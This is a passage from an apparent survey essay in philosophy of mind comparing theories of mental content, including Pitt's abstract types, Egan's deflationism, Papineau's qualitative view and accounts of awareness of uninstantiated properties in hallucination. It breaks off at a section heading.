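Sacchi also argues that a concept is public only if having it makes a difference to how people behave, but we can imagine creatures who use the word "cat" exactly as we do and whose thoughts have a different phenomenal character. Pitt answers a similar objection by pointing out that people know that others have livers without looking inside them. Members of one species are built alike, so someone who is poked in the eye with a stick probably feels what anyone else would. And when we can't tell from the circumstances what a person is thinking, we can ask. The comparison with livers is imperfect, because nobody has observed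 another person's mind the way surgeons have observed livers. Still, being able to imagine a mismatch shows only that we can't be certain, and we may not need certainty, as Margolis and Laurence say of communication.

### Whether types bring abstract objects back

Pitt assumes that the shared types are abstract objects that exist independently of minds, and he accepts that this makes his view "platonistic". Mark Balaguer objected that contents are then no longer mental on this view. Pitt answers that a theory that identifies pain with a type of brain state is still physicalist, even though types are abstract.

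That is a reasonable defence of the name, but it doesn't make contents concrete. On Pitt's view, Nadia and her brother share the type, while the token in her head sends her to the kitchen. The token is only an instance of the content, so the content that people share still doesn't cause what they do.

One advantage of Pitt's contents over Frege's is that Nadia doesn't have to grasp them. Her thought is an instance of the type, just as her bottle is an instance of a certain make. Bourget needs a special relation to abstract objects, but Pitt needs only something like instantiation, which anyone who believes in universals already accepts.

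Another option is that contents are tokens, as Mendelovici says, and that sharing a type is just being alike. Two people can have the same type of kidney without there being an abstract kidney. If similarity does require universals, they could be Aristotelian ones, which exist only in the states that have them. This version keeps contents concrete, but it doesn't account for contents that nobody has ever thought. Christopher Peacocke argued that there are concepts no human will ever acquire, perhaps because the sun will destroy us first. Margolis and Laurence answer that these are types of mental representation without tokens, and Pitt says much the same about thoughts too complex for any finite mind. But a type that exists without tokens is a Platonic universal. To avoid abstract objects altogether, one has to deny that there are unthought contents, and so accept that before there were minds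 there was no truth that there were rocks, even though there were rocks.

Margolis and Laurence accept that types are abstract. They distinguish the psychological account of concepts from its rival by whether concepts have tokens. By that standard, a defender of the Aspect View may believe in abstract objects as long as those objects have, or could have, instances in minds.

Pitt considers a further problem with treating contents as types. Any figure that is a triangle is also a three-sided figure, because of how the two types are related. If contents are types, and one content entails another, then perhaps anyone who thinks the first must also think the second. But nobody thinks everything that follows from her thoughts. Pitt suggests that entailment concerns the truth of contents, not their occurrence in thought. If the first content is true, the second must be too, but someone can think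 the first without its being true and without thinking the second. He regards the objection as inconclusive, since nobody has a good account of what entailment between types consists in.

Scott Soames and Peter Hanks have developed theories on which propositions are types of mental act. Soames earlier held that propositions are structures like ⟨⟨Scott⟩, running⟩. On the newer account, the proposition that the fridge is cold is a type of act that people perform when they think of the fridge as cold, which philosophers call predicating coldness of the fridge. The newer account avoids Jeffrey King's objection that a list is neither true nor false, because someone who thinks of the fridge as cold does represent it as cold. The proposition is true if the fridge is as anyone who performs the act represents it.

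Soames holds that predicating coldness of the fridge is only entertaining the thought that it is cold, and that judging takes something more. Hanks thinks predicating is already judging. But someone can say "If the fridge is cold, the beer is fine" without judging that the fridge is cold. Hanks answers that the word "if" cancels the speaker's commitment, though it is hard to see how the act could still be one of judging without that commitment.

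Most philosophers think of propositions as sets or functions, which have no tokens, so Pitt concludes that the contents of thoughts are probably not propositions. Soames and Hanks instead keep propositions and change the account of what they are. Their theory resembles Pitt's because the tokens are events in people's minds, but it doesn't confine content to the mind. They assume that people can think about the fridge and about coldness, and explain how people put the two together. They also have to address acts that nobody has performed.

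### A blue triangle beside a red square

Suppose Nadia sees a blue triangle beside a red square. If contents are ways of representing, she sees *bluely*, *triangularly*, *redly* and *squarely*. This is a form of adverbialism, an older theory that used such adverbs to describe perception without mentioning any objects of experience. In 1977 Frank Jackson raised the many-property problem for adverbialism. If Nadia instead sees a red triangle beside a blue square, the same four adverbs apply. Their order makes no difference, so two different experiences get the same description. In the scene she sees, blue goes with the triangle because one object is both blue and triangular. Her experience can't pair blue with triangular in the same way, because all four ways of seeing belong to that one experience.

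An adverbialist can combine each pair of adverbs into one. Nadia then sees *blue-triangularly* and *red-squarely* in the first case, and *red-triangularly* and *blue-squarely* in the second. But someone who sees a blue triangle also has an experience of blue. If *blue-triangularly* has no parts, nothing explains why. The "blue" in it is like the "cat" in "cattle", which has nothing to do with cats. Crane and Grzankowski, in *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, think the adverbialist's best reply is to call the connection a brute fact, though they find this ad hoc.

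They also argue that rival theories have much the same problem. Defenders of the abstract view can say that Nadia's experience has the content that something is blue and triangular, which entails that something is blue. But that content also entails that something is blue and 2 + 2 = 4, which is not part of what she sees. Defenders of the abstract view therefore have to say which entailments matter to experience, and they have no good explanation of why those do and others don't. Similarly, defenders of the Naive View have to explain why Nadia experiences the triangle's colour but not its microscopic properties.

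This shows that adverbialism is not the only theory with the problem, but it doesn't show that every theory has it to the same degree. The abstract view can easily distinguish the two scenes, because the content that something is blue and triangular, and something is red and square, already pairs the colours with the shapes. Crane and Grzankowski also grant that the abstract view doesn't need a new brute fact for each connection between experiences.

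The defender in Bourget and Mendelovici replies that every theory of content has to explain structure. Believers in abstract propositions, for example, have to explain how Jason, Patti and loving combine into the proposition that Jason loves Patti. The Aspect View could say that Nadia's experience has an experience of a blue triangle and an experience of a red square as parts, but it would then have to explain what makes the whole more than a collection of its parts. One could instead take the whole to be basic and the parts to depend on it, but it seems possible to think about Patti without thinking that Jason loves her. Mendelovici now thinks that wholes and parts are both fundamental, though she admits that this position has problems.

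Some adverbialists have looked for a better grammar. In D'Ambrosio's *A New Perceptual Adverbialism* (2019), phrases such as "a blue triangle" modify the verb "see" as adverbs do, which is meant to distinguish the two scenes. The theory also treats perceiving as an activity that can succeed or fail, and only a successful perceiver is related to a particular object. But in *Beyond adverbialism* (2023), Gow argues that the debate has concentrated too much on words. She thinks existing replies to Jackson fail to explain what in the mind puts the blue with the triangle, so she proposes a new non-relational theory. If mental states are brain states, part of the answer may come from neuroscientific work on the binding problem, the question of how the brain keeps a thing's colour together with its shape.

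### Where is the aspect?

When Nadia attends to her experience, she finds a blue triangle and nothing mental that is "bluish-trianglish". The believer in abstract contents in the dialogue therefore objects that the Aspect View has its own inventory problem, since it relies on things that nobody can find.

The defender answers that Nadia does find the aspect but doesn't recognise it as part of her mind. It seems to be on the table because the content also includes a location. The critic complains that this merely relabels everything Nadia is aware of. That is fair as a complaint about lack of evidence. Introspection will seem to reveal a triangle on the table whether or not the Aspect View is right, so what Nadia finds is no evidence for either side.

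The objection's claim that people find only the properties of outer things is most convincing for steady features such as the green of a tree's leaves. Mendelovici thinks it is much less convincing for some other experiences. When someone holds up a finger and looks past it at something far away, for example, the finger seems to be in two places at once. A white wall partly in shadow looks white all over, yet in some sense it also looks grey in places. Mendelovici still thinks these odd appearances represent something. In her view, the experience does present the finger as being in two places, but people don't believe it. These cases weaken the objection, but they don't show that anyone has found a mental aspect and recognised it as one.

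### How an aspect of a mind could be true

A pain is neither true nor false. If the content of a thought is a phenomenal character, as Pitt's comparison with pain suggests, it is unclear why a thought should be true or false. Pitt answers that the phenomenal character of thought, unlike that of pain, is representational by its nature, but this states the difference without explaining it.

Mendelovici's explanation relies on the distinction between the cognitive and alethic roles of content. On her account, the contents people think with usually set conditions for truth only with the help of other contents, because thinkers themselves accept conditions that the world has to meet for their thoughts to be true. For perception, the condition might be that the world is just like the experience except that it isn't mental. People need not consciously think of these conditions. For example, Nadia's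 acceptance might consist partly in her readiness to admit she was wrong if she opens the fridge and finds no beer.

This also suggests an answer to the worry about similar contents. Nadia and her flatmate contradict each other if their beliefs could not both be true, even if their contents are only roughly alike. But then whether they disagree depends on the conditions each of them accepts, and these would have to match well enough.

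The dialogue's believer in abstract contents asks how anyone could set conditions about the world without already being able to refer to something. The defender replies that people can refer directly to their own contents and other mental items, and build up from there. The believer also finds the account too complicated, because an experience of a blue triangle seems to show Nadia how things would have to be for it to be accurate, without her setting any further condition.

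The defender responds that the abstract view has a gap too, because a proposition is distinct from its obtaining. Bourget thinks that a proposition's being true is the same as its obtaining, so the content is already what has to obtain. His account of truth is simpler. Most people who believe in propositions think they are true or false by nature, whereas an aspect of a mind has to get its truth conditions from something else.

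If a conscious state gets its truth conditions from outside consciousness, it may be misleading to say that conscious states represent by their nature. David Papineau, who regards experience as purely qualitative, argues that this form of the Aspect View is hard to tell apart from his own. Mendelovici replies that what people think or experience at least constrains what would make the thought or experience true. We can sensibly worry that all our experiences are wrong, as they could be if we were brains in vats. She argues that this worry is about whether the world is as it appears to us, not merely about whether our experiences have their usual causes.

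## The view that the state is concrete and its content an abstract label

Defenders of the Aspect View put content in the mind so that thinkers don't have to grasp anything outside it. Some philosophers avoid that requirement in another way, by keeping contents abstract but treating them as labels for concrete states. When a thermometer in Nadia's kitchen reads 20 °C, we use the number 20 to specify the physical state of the air. The number is abstract, but the air doesn't have to grasp it to be warm. Similarly, on this view, a concrete state in Nadia's head causes her to go to the kitchen, and people use the abstract proposition that there is beer in the fridge to say which state it is.

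On this view, the features that made content puzzling belong to two different things, a proposition and a state. The proposition can be true or false and can apply to many people. It need not cause anything, because the state does that, and nobody else has to share the state. Nadia and her brother agree because the same proposition labels a state in each of them, just as two rooms can both be at 20 °C. The drawback is that only the states, and not the contents that label them, make a difference to what people do.

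### Three temperatures

According to Robert Matthews in *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), several philosophers, including Paul Churchland, Robert Stalnaker and Donald Davidson, began to compare beliefs with physical magnitudes in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, separates a weaker version of the idea from a stronger one. The weaker version, which he finds in Churchland (1979), is mostly about grammar. "Nadia believes that there is beer in the fridge" seems to relate Nadia to a proposition, but "believes that there is beer in the fridge" is really one long predicate for a property she has on her own. The stronger version, which Matthews developed in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), is that someone could write a theory of measurement for beliefs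 like those for length and mass.

Such a theory assigns numbers to things so that certain relations among the numbers match relations among the things. For length, let f(a) be the number assigned to rod a, and let a ∘ b be two rods laid end to end. The assignment has to meet two conditions:

- f(a) ≤ f(b) exactly when a is no longer than b
- f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

Two rods of length 2, laid end to end, match a rod of length 4. Mathematicians call an assignment that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. Glauer points out that nothing about the number 5 itself makes it suitable for a length of five centimetres or a mass of five kilograms; it stands for a length only because of its place on a scale.

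Some relations among the numbers tell us nothing about the things measured. Suppose Nadia takes three temperatures at home:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 10 | 50 |
| Kitchen | 20 | 68 |
| Bathwater | 40 | 104 |

The ratios between these temperatures change with the scale, so they are not facts about the rooms or the water. The ratio of the kitchen's temperature to the cellar's is 20/10, or 2, in Celsius, but 68/50, or 1.36, in Fahrenheit. The ratio of the bathwater's temperature to the kitchen's is also 2 in Celsius, but about 1.53 in Fahrenheit.

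Ratios of differences do not change. In Celsius, the step from kitchen to bathwater divided by the step from cellar to kitchen is (40 − 20)/(20 − 10) = 2. In Fahrenheit it is (104 − 68)/(68 − 50) = 36/18 = 2. The reason is that F = 1.8C + 32. Subtracting one Fahrenheit reading from another removes the 32, and dividing one difference by another removes the 1.8. The order of the three temperatures also stays the same. (Ratios of temperatures do mean something on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale the kitchen is only about 3.5 per cent hotter than the cellar.)

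### What belongs to the state and what to the scale

If propositions are labels, some of their features should reflect the state they label and others only the labelling system. On Matthews's proposal, as Glauer describes it, inferential relations among propositions match causal relations among mental states. Suppose Nadia believes that the beer is in the fridge or the cellar, and then finds that it isn't in the cellar. These two beliefs cause a third, that the beer is in the fridge, and the proposition labelling the third follows from those labelling the other two. Her brother can therefore predict her conclusion by working out what follows, as a builder can add the lengths of two planks to predict whether they will span a gap.

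The match is only partial. Every proposition entails infinitely many others, and Nadia draws very few of those conclusions. To expect her to draw them all would be like expecting a rod seven centimetres long to have something prime about it. (In inches, its length is about 2.76.)

Other features seem to belong only to the scale. We can list the parts of the proposition that the fridge is cold with either the fridge or coldness first, without saying anything different about Nadia. Even the fact that the proposition has parts may not reflect anything about her. Glauer warns against inferring from it that her brain state must have one part for the fridge and another for coldness. Believers in inner words think it does, and they may be right, but they need evidence about how people think rather than how propositions are built.

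Glauer applies this view to a dispute over a patient called DF, who can put a card into a slot although she can't report which way the slot is turned. Jason Stanley holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of propositional knowledge. Toribio objected that DF knows how to post the card but can't have the propositional knowledge, since she can't report the slot's orientation. Glauer thinks this objection fails because it is about DF's psychological state, while Stanley's theory is about the labels people use for such states. Glauer also rejects Stanley's claim to have discovered the nature of practical knowledge, because studying the labels doesn't reveal the nature of the states, just as studying the centigrade scale doesn't reveal the nature of temperature.

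The comparison with temperature does not by itself explain how Nadia can be wrong, since the air in her kitchen has a temperature but cannot be mistaken. If we assigned propositions to her states only by how those states cause one another, many assignments would fit equally well, and nothing would connect any of them to her fridge. Matthews therefore includes relations to perception in the structure. Nadia's state gets its label partly because seeing beer in the fridge would normally produce it, and she is mistaken if the proposition that labels it is false. Glauer says that once the rule for assigning labels is in place, which proposition a state gets is an objective question.

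But nobody has yet stated the rule. Without it, the claim that propositions can label mental states is very weak, because homomorphisms are easy to find. Glauer remarks that propositions could probably label the movements of the sun and stars too. He also doubts that the labels attach to anything in the head. People ascribe beliefs on the basis of what others do, see and hear, so the labels may classify patterns of behaviour. Nadia's brother can tell that she knows the earth is round without knowing when she learned it or anything about her brain. If Glauer is right about this, contents are still abstract labels, but not for neural states.

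### Whether a belief has a Fahrenheit

In *Numbers and Propositions*, Crane (1992) defends his 1990 objection to the analogy. A bag of sugar that weighs 1 kilogram also weighs about 2.2 pounds, and the choice between these numbers is arbitrary because both label the same weight. But if we replace the proposition that there is beer in the fridge with the proposition that there is milk in it, we describe a different belief. Crane allows that choosing a language is like choosing a unit, since "There is beer in the fridge" and "Es ist Bier im Kühlschrank" label Nadia's belief equally well. But both sentences express the same proposition, and the choice of proposition is not arbitrary. He takes this as a strong sign that belief really is a relation to a proposition, much as being a son is a relation to one particular father.

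Joseph Melia replied that we do have to make an arbitrary choice, for example between a set of possible worlds and the matching function. Crane answered that the set and the function play the same role, because they are true in the same conditions and represent the world as being the same way. He added that we still have to choose between kilograms and pounds after settling which sets numbers are, whereas settling what propositions are leaves no further choice about Nadia's belief.

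Green's *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* (1999) contains a more ambitious reply, which is that a different but equally adequate scheme for interpreting a person could assign a different proposition to the same belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representation, Dennett similarly thinks that two substantially different sets of beliefs might explain someone's behaviour equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which set the person has.

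This would answer Crane, but it needs an example as clear as the Fahrenheit one. A familiar kind of example, from W. V. Quine, replaces ordinary things with brief stages of them. On such a scheme, Nadia believes that there is now a stage of some beer in her fridge. But that is true exactly when there is beer in the fridge, so Crane could say that the two propositions play the same role. A scheme whose propositions were true in different circumstances from the ordinary ones would be a better rival, but it is harder to believe that it would explain Nadia's behaviour equally well.

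A defender of the analogy can instead grant that beliefs have no units and question what follows. Counts have no units either. Six bottles on a table can't be counted as thirteen by switching to another scale, but few people would conclude that the bottles have a deeper relation to the number six than a one-kilogram bag of sugar has to the number one. The lack of a choice of scale may show only that the labels fit closely. Crane has found a real difference between numbers and propositions, but it is not enough to show that believing is a relation to something abstract.

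### Content as a gloss

Egan defends a related view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). On her view, the states that neuroscientists call representations are real causes of behaviour, but their contents depend partly on what the scientists want to explain. An earlier chapter, *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the idea with a machine that adds. Engineers pair the machine's physical states with numbers. The states paired with 2 and 3 together cause the machine to enter the state paired with 5, and likewise for other numbers. The machine adds because of how its states cause one another, and the numbers are a compact way of describing that pattern.

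Computational neuroscientists describe brains in much the same way. An early stage of vision takes in light intensities at different points of an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes, which helps to find edges. The system that controls movement subtracts one vector from another, which helps someone reach for a cup. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan sees little point in asking whether the neurons *really* represent those vectors. The mathematical description is good if it captures the causal organisation behind the ability.

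Egan's "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function the brain computes, the steps, structures and processes involved, and how the brain's inner states correlate with things in the animal's normal surroundings. She thinks this is enough to explain why the animal succeeds or fails at a task. If a scientist adds that a structure represents an edge, Egan calls this a gloss, meaning an informal characterisation.

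Egan's main example is the state in a frog's brain that triggers a flick of the tongue. Philosophers have disagreed about whether it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, which normally occur together. Egan thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. *Fly* is a good choice for explaining the frog's place in its environment, and *small dark moving thing* for explaining how its visual system works. But not every choice is legitimate, and nobody could justify interpreting the state as representing share prices unless it tracked the stock market.

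According to Egan, a gloss has several uses. It connects the mathematics to the ability scientists set out to explain, such as seeing where things are, and helps them keep track of information as it moves through the system. It can also stand in for a theory nobody has worked out yet, and it lets scientists call some runs of a process accurate and others mistaken. But the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and Egan denies that any special relation connects the state to what it represents.

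A commenter on Egan's summary objected that anyone who calls something a prey-catching mechanism has already interpreted it, so the theory proper is not free of interpretation. Egan answered that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but their explanation need not mention content. That seems right as far as it goes. A doctor can likewise explain why a patient feels run-down entirely in terms of low iron.

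Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of Egan's account "uneasy bedfellows". One source of unease is that a vehicle is, by definition, a state that carries a content. If content depends on a scientist's purposes, then whether the state is a vehicle depends on them too, even though the firing of the neurons doesn't. According to *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, treating content as a convenient label removes the main reason for positing mental representations. Egan could accept much of this, because she needs the inner states to be real but cares less whether "representation" is the best word for them.

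Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's account as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Mark Sprevak has examined fictionalism about neural representation, the view that talk of neurons representing things is a useful fiction. On this view, a neuroscientist's statement that a cell represents edges is like a physics teacher's talk of frictionless planes, which isn't literally true but helps to describe and predict real things. Scientists can offer Egan's glosses without such pretence, as sincere but rough descriptions of real causes.

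Both views are harder to defend when they cover people as well as neurons. A fiction needs someone to make it up, and a gloss needs someone with a purpose, but anyone with a purpose is already in a state with content. If the contents of the neuroscientist's own mental states are also fictions or glosses, they seem to depend on another person's purposes, and so on without end. A fictionalist could avoid this by limiting the claim to neurons and giving a different account of people's thoughts. Egan can't easily do the same, because she also applies her account to everyday talk about beliefs and to perceptual experience.

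### The same calculation on different features

Realists answer that content helps explain the phenomena in at least some of neuroscience. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts the demanding standard he finds in Egan's work, that content belongs to the theory proper only if a natural relation fixes it and scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another. He argues that content meets this standard in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques.

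Chang and Tsao marked landmarks on pictures of 200 faces and described each face with 50 numbers. Half of the numbers described shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half described appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They could model a face cell's response as a dot product, which is the sum of the face's 50 numbers after each is multiplied by a weight specific to that cell. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance.

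In a simplified version, four numbers describe a face, the first two for shape and the last two for appearance. Suppose a face has the numbers (2, 1, 3, 0). A shape cell with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) responds with 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. An appearance cell with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) responds with 0 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. The cells perform the same calculation and get the same result, but they respond to different aspects of the face. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao tell the cells apart by their content. They can't tell them apart by location alone, because they found some cells of each kind in both of the brain regions they studied.

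One could reply that the cells compute different functions because their weights differ. Heemskerk answers that the weights come from how each cell responds to features of real faces, so mathematics doesn't determine them. Egan has a better reply, because her theory proper already includes correlations between inner states and the outside world. She can agree that one cell responds to shape and the other to appearance. She only has to deny that calling this "representing" adds to the explanation.

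Heemskerk requires more than correlation, however. He counts information as content only if other parts of the brain can decode it, because otherwise changing the information would make no difference to the animal. Suppose all faces went flat, each began to emit its own sound, and the shape cells came to carry information about the sounds. The monkey would either fail to recognise faces or have to recognise them by a different method. On his account, a change of content would therefore change how the system works.

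The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. Chang and Tsao used recordings of the monkeys' cells to reconstruct the faces the monkeys were looking at, which shows what experimenters can decode. They suggest that the monkey's brain decodes the faces in a similar way, but Heemskerk grants that this needs further testing. In 2018 Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of the information experimenters could decode from brain activity was related to behaviour.

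If further tests support Heemskerk, both sides could agree that the cells carry information about shape and that the rest of the brain uses it. Egan could still object that the information doesn't determine exactly one content. Heemskerk replies that content needs to be only as precise as other things scientists posit. The reply is fair because more than one mathematical function can model the same neural structure, and Egan still includes the function in the theory proper. But Heemskerk uses "content" for the thing in the world that a state represents, such as the shape of a face. His argument could show that neuroscience needs the relation between cells and faces without showing whether what a cell represents is a concrete feature of one face or an abstract property.

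### Experience as paint

Egan makes content depend partly on someone's purposes. David Papineau thinks natural facts fix what an experience represents, but like Egan he separates the concrete state from its content. On what Papineau (2023) calls the qualitative view, in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, conscious experiences are intrinsic states of people and do not essentially relate them to anything else. Some philosophers hold that experience contains "mental paint", qualities of its own in addition to what it represents, but Papineau writes that in his view "it's all paint".

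Papineau compares experiences to written sentences. The marks in "Elvis once visited Paris" represent a visit to Paris, but the same marks could have meant something else or nothing at all. An experience of a yellow ball represents a yellow ball only because such balls typically cause experiences like it, and because the experience leads people to act in ways that suit yellow balls. In different surroundings, it could have felt the same and represented something else. Papineau therefore treats the phenomenal character of an experience as belonging to the vehicle, whereas Pitt takes the phenomenal character of a thought to be its content.

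One of Papineau's arguments targets philosophers who explain how an experience feels by what it represents, and explain what it represents by what it correlates with. On their view, two people in the same inner state would have different feelings if that state correlated with different things in their surroundings. Papineau finds this hard to believe. He accepts that there are facts about what experiences represent, but he thinks they are abstract. Since he also thinks that abstract facts can't cause anything, he concludes that a conscious experience can't consist in representing something.

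Papineau thinks experience has structure. When Nadia watches a yellow ball roll across the floor, for example, some elements of her experience stay together and change in an orderly way. Papineau calls such a cluster a quasi-object and its features quasi-properties. The quasi-object is not a ball, and it is not yellow in the way balls are.

### What Papineau may have left out

Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with Papineau that experiences are intrinsic states, not relations to anything abstract. She objects that he leaves out what people think or experience. When he says that experiences represent only contingently, he means that they have their truth conditions only contingently. But if Nadia's experience contains a quasi-ball, the quasi-ball is part of what she experiences, whatever her surroundings are like. Mendelovici therefore counts quasi-objects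 as contents and concludes that, in one important sense, experiences do represent by their nature.

In his *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), Papineau replies that Mendelovici has described only vehicles. Quasi-objects have a phenomenal character and a structure, but he sees nothing in them that represents anything beyond them. He doesn't mind if others call this structure "intentionality". That part of the disagreement is largely about words, since both philosophers believe in the same concrete states. Anyone who defines content by its cognitive role, as what a person has in mind, has reason to side with Mendelovici, while anyone who requires content to set conditions for truth has reason to side with Papineau.

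Papineau and Mendelovici also disagree about how people know their own experiences. Papineau thinks people usually identify an experience by noticing what it inclines them to believe. Mendelovici imagines two people whose colour experiences are swapped, so that tomatoes look to one of them as grass looks to the other. Both are inclined to believe that tomatoes are red, so on Papineau's account neither could tell by introspection which experience she was having. This is a good objection to his account of introspection, but he could give up that account and keep the qualitative view.

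Their disagreement about truth is substantive. Suppose a computer supplies a brain in a vat with experiences, and the brain's experiences of a yellow ball reliably correlate with a certain state of the computer. If correlations fix truth conditions, most of these experiences are true. Mendelovici argues that this would not comfort a brain worried about being in a vat. She also imagines a swamp person, who comes into existence by chance as an exact duplicate of someone else. On theories like Papineau's, which appeal to the history of a state, the duplicate's experiences have no truth conditions. But the duplicate could wonder whether things are as they appear.

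Papineau shares the intuition that the brain in the vat is mistaken, but he can't see how the world could "conform" to an experience in the way Mendelovici needs. He assumes she would not appeal to resemblance, since she sharply distinguishes the world of experience from the world beyond it. She could say instead that an experience is true if something has the power to produce experiences of that kind, but then the brain would be right, because the computer has that power. Papineau prefers to look for an explanation of the brain's mistake in naturalistic theories of representation, which he says offer several.

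Mendelovici admits her side has a serious problem. She compares experience to a film playing in the head. Nothing in the film can specify how the world has to match it, because any instructions in the film would be "just more movie". Direct reference to one's own experiences might solve this, but she says it remains to be seen whether it works.

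## Whether experience puts us in touch with properties that nothing has

Suppose Nadia has a high fever and hallucinates a green apple on the kitchen table. Her experience would have been different if the apple had looked red, and the obvious way to describe the difference is to mention green. Several philosophers conclude that Nadia is aware of greenness itself, although nothing in the room is green. If they are right, a hallucination can make someone aware of a universal, which would be evidence for the abstract view of content.

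Schellenberg (2011), in *Ontological Minimalism about Phenomenology*, quotes Fred Dretske's answer to his own question of whether people can really be aware of uninstantiated universals: "Yes, we can, and, yes, we sometimes are." Johnston (2004), in *The Obscure Object of Hallucination*, develops the idea further. When Nadia sees a real apple, she is aware of a particular thing that has a complex of qualities and relations, such as being green, round and to the left of the bread. Johnston calls this complex a sensible profile. When she hallucinates, she is aware of the profile without the apple. As Speaks (2006) explains in *Johnston on hallucination and direct realism*, this allows a hallucination to resemble seeing, while still allowing that people see the apple itself when there is one.

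*Necessarily Veridical Hallucinations* (Gow 2023) also counts Pautz (2007), in *Intentionalism and perceptual presence*, among the supporters. Schellenberg instead reads Pautz as holding that a hallucination's content includes properties but that the person need not stand in a relation of awareness to them. The difference may be small, since she notes that anyone who explains how an experience feels by the properties in its content arguably needs that relation too.

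### Looking for the experience and finding the apple

One argument for the view starts from G. E. Moore's 1903 remark that when we examine a sensation of blue, we "see nothing but the blue". Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Tye claims in *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism* that a person who introspects while seeing something is aware only of features of things outside her, such as the colours and shapes of surfaces, and not of her experience or its features.

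According to Tye, anyone who is aware of a thing can at least ask "What's that?" about it. Someone looking straight at a perfectly camouflaged moth on a tree trunk can't ask this about the moth, so she isn't aware of it. Tye thinks we aren't aware of our own experiences either. Nadia can know *that* she is having an experience of an apple without being aware of the experience, just as someone facing away from the oven can hear a timer and know that the muffins are done without being aware of the muffins.

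Tye infers that if the qualities we find in introspection don't belong to the experience, they are probably qualities that the experience represents. He also infers that they determine what the experience is like, which is the central claim of representationalism. He then extends this to hallucination. When Nadia hallucinates a green apple on the table and attends to its green, that green is not a feature of her mind or of anything on the table, so she must be attending to a quality that nothing in front of her has.

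Crane, in *Is there a perceptual relation?*, rejects both parts of the argument. When he takes off his glasses, he sees things blurrily, but the things don't seem to have blurry edges. Tye answers that the experience contains less information about where the edges are. Crane accepts this but sees no reason to deny that the blurriness belongs to the experience. His other objection, which matters more for Nadia, is about hallucination. Transparency is attractive because when we look at the sea, we find the real blue of the sea. In a hallucination there is no blue thing, so this observation does not show what a hallucinating person finds. Tye grants that extending transparency to hallucination is contentious, and he needs a separate argument for it.

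### What Mary could learn from a hallucination

Tye uses a variation on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Tye points out that she could learn this just as well if her first experience of red were a hallucination. He thinks this is because she would still get a good "look" at redness.

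Mary's cousin, whom Tye calls Mary*, grew up in a similar room but knows less about colour. When she comes out, she hallucinates something red next to something orange and something green, and learns that red is more like orange than like green. Tye, who takes the example from Johnston, argues that she could not learn this unless she were aware of the three colours. Pautz replies that she is aware only of the fact that red is more like orange. Tye objects that she has no coloured things in front of her to compare, and he finds it implausible that a hallucination directly reveals a general truth about everything red, orange or green. He concludes that her knowledge of the fact depends on her awareness of the colours.

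Johnston adds that hallucinations can introduce people to new qualities but not to new individuals. If Nadia hallucinates a shade she has never seen, she can think about that shade afterwards. But hallucinating a bearded stranger does not enable her to think about a man she couldn't think about before. We should expect this difference if the shade is there for her to be aware of and the stranger is not.

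These cases make it hard to deny that a hallucination can teach someone about colours. They support awareness of uninstantiated properties only if the person couldn't learn the same thing without it, and some philosophers think they could. The cases also don't require properties that nothing *anywhere* has, since there are red things outside Mary's room.

### Colours without instances

An Aristotelian about universals can therefore accept much of this. Nothing on the table has the green of Nadia's apple, but the grass outside does. Johnston says only that the profile has no instance in the scene before the eyes, and Tye calls the qualities "locally un-instantiated". Perhaps no apple anywhere matches Nadia's hallucination in every detail, but its green, its roundness and its position relative to the bread each have instances somewhere.

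Some colours may have no instances. In *The possible worlds theory of visual experience*, Averill and Gottlieb (2021) quote the vision scientist Leo Hurvich on how to see one. Someone in the dark looks at a small patch of green light with a wavelength of about 500 nanometres. When the light goes off, she sees a red after-image, and if she superimposes it on a small red patch, she sees a red more saturated than a narrow band of the spectrum can produce. Averill and Gottlieb believe that nothing actual has this "supersaturated" red. They also cite the missing shade of blue, which David Hume imagined a person might never have seen although she knew the shades on either side of it. They argue that Aristotelians would have to call hallucinations of such colours impossible, though there is reason to think that some occur.

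The Aristotelian can still reply that a mind that represents the ordinary colours might be able to represent these two as well. Supersaturated red has the same hue as some ordinary reds but is more saturated, so the mind might extend the scale of saturation. The missing blue lies between two other blues, so the mind might fill the gap.

That reply fails for primitive redness, the simple quality that a ripe tomato seems to have all over its skin. According to physics, the skin reflects some wavelengths of light more than others. Some philosophers argue that this tendency is not the quality we seem to see, and that no surface has that quality. If they are right, the same presumably goes for every other colour. A mind then could not work out redness from neighbouring colours, because they have no instances either, or from simpler parts, because it has none. Redness would have to be a Platonic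 universal, and it would be involved whenever someone looked at a real tomato, not only during fevers or laboratory experiments.

Tye avoids this problem because he thinks colours belong to surfaces. A defender of the Aspect View could instead say that redness belongs to the experience and that we mistakenly project it onto the tomato. Tye objects that an experience of blue is not itself blue, but the defender can agree that it isn't blue in the way paint is.

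Bourget accepts Platonic universals. He replies to people who find them extravagant that we have reason to believe in properties that nothing has if we can't explain what experience presents without them. This is a respectable form of argument, and physicists have argued for unseen particles in much the same way. But a particle explains what we observe by having effects, whereas a Platonic universal usually has none, and Papineau objects to the view for this reason. Bourget's argument also requires that no other theory can explain what experience presents without such properties.

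### Gow's argument from after-images

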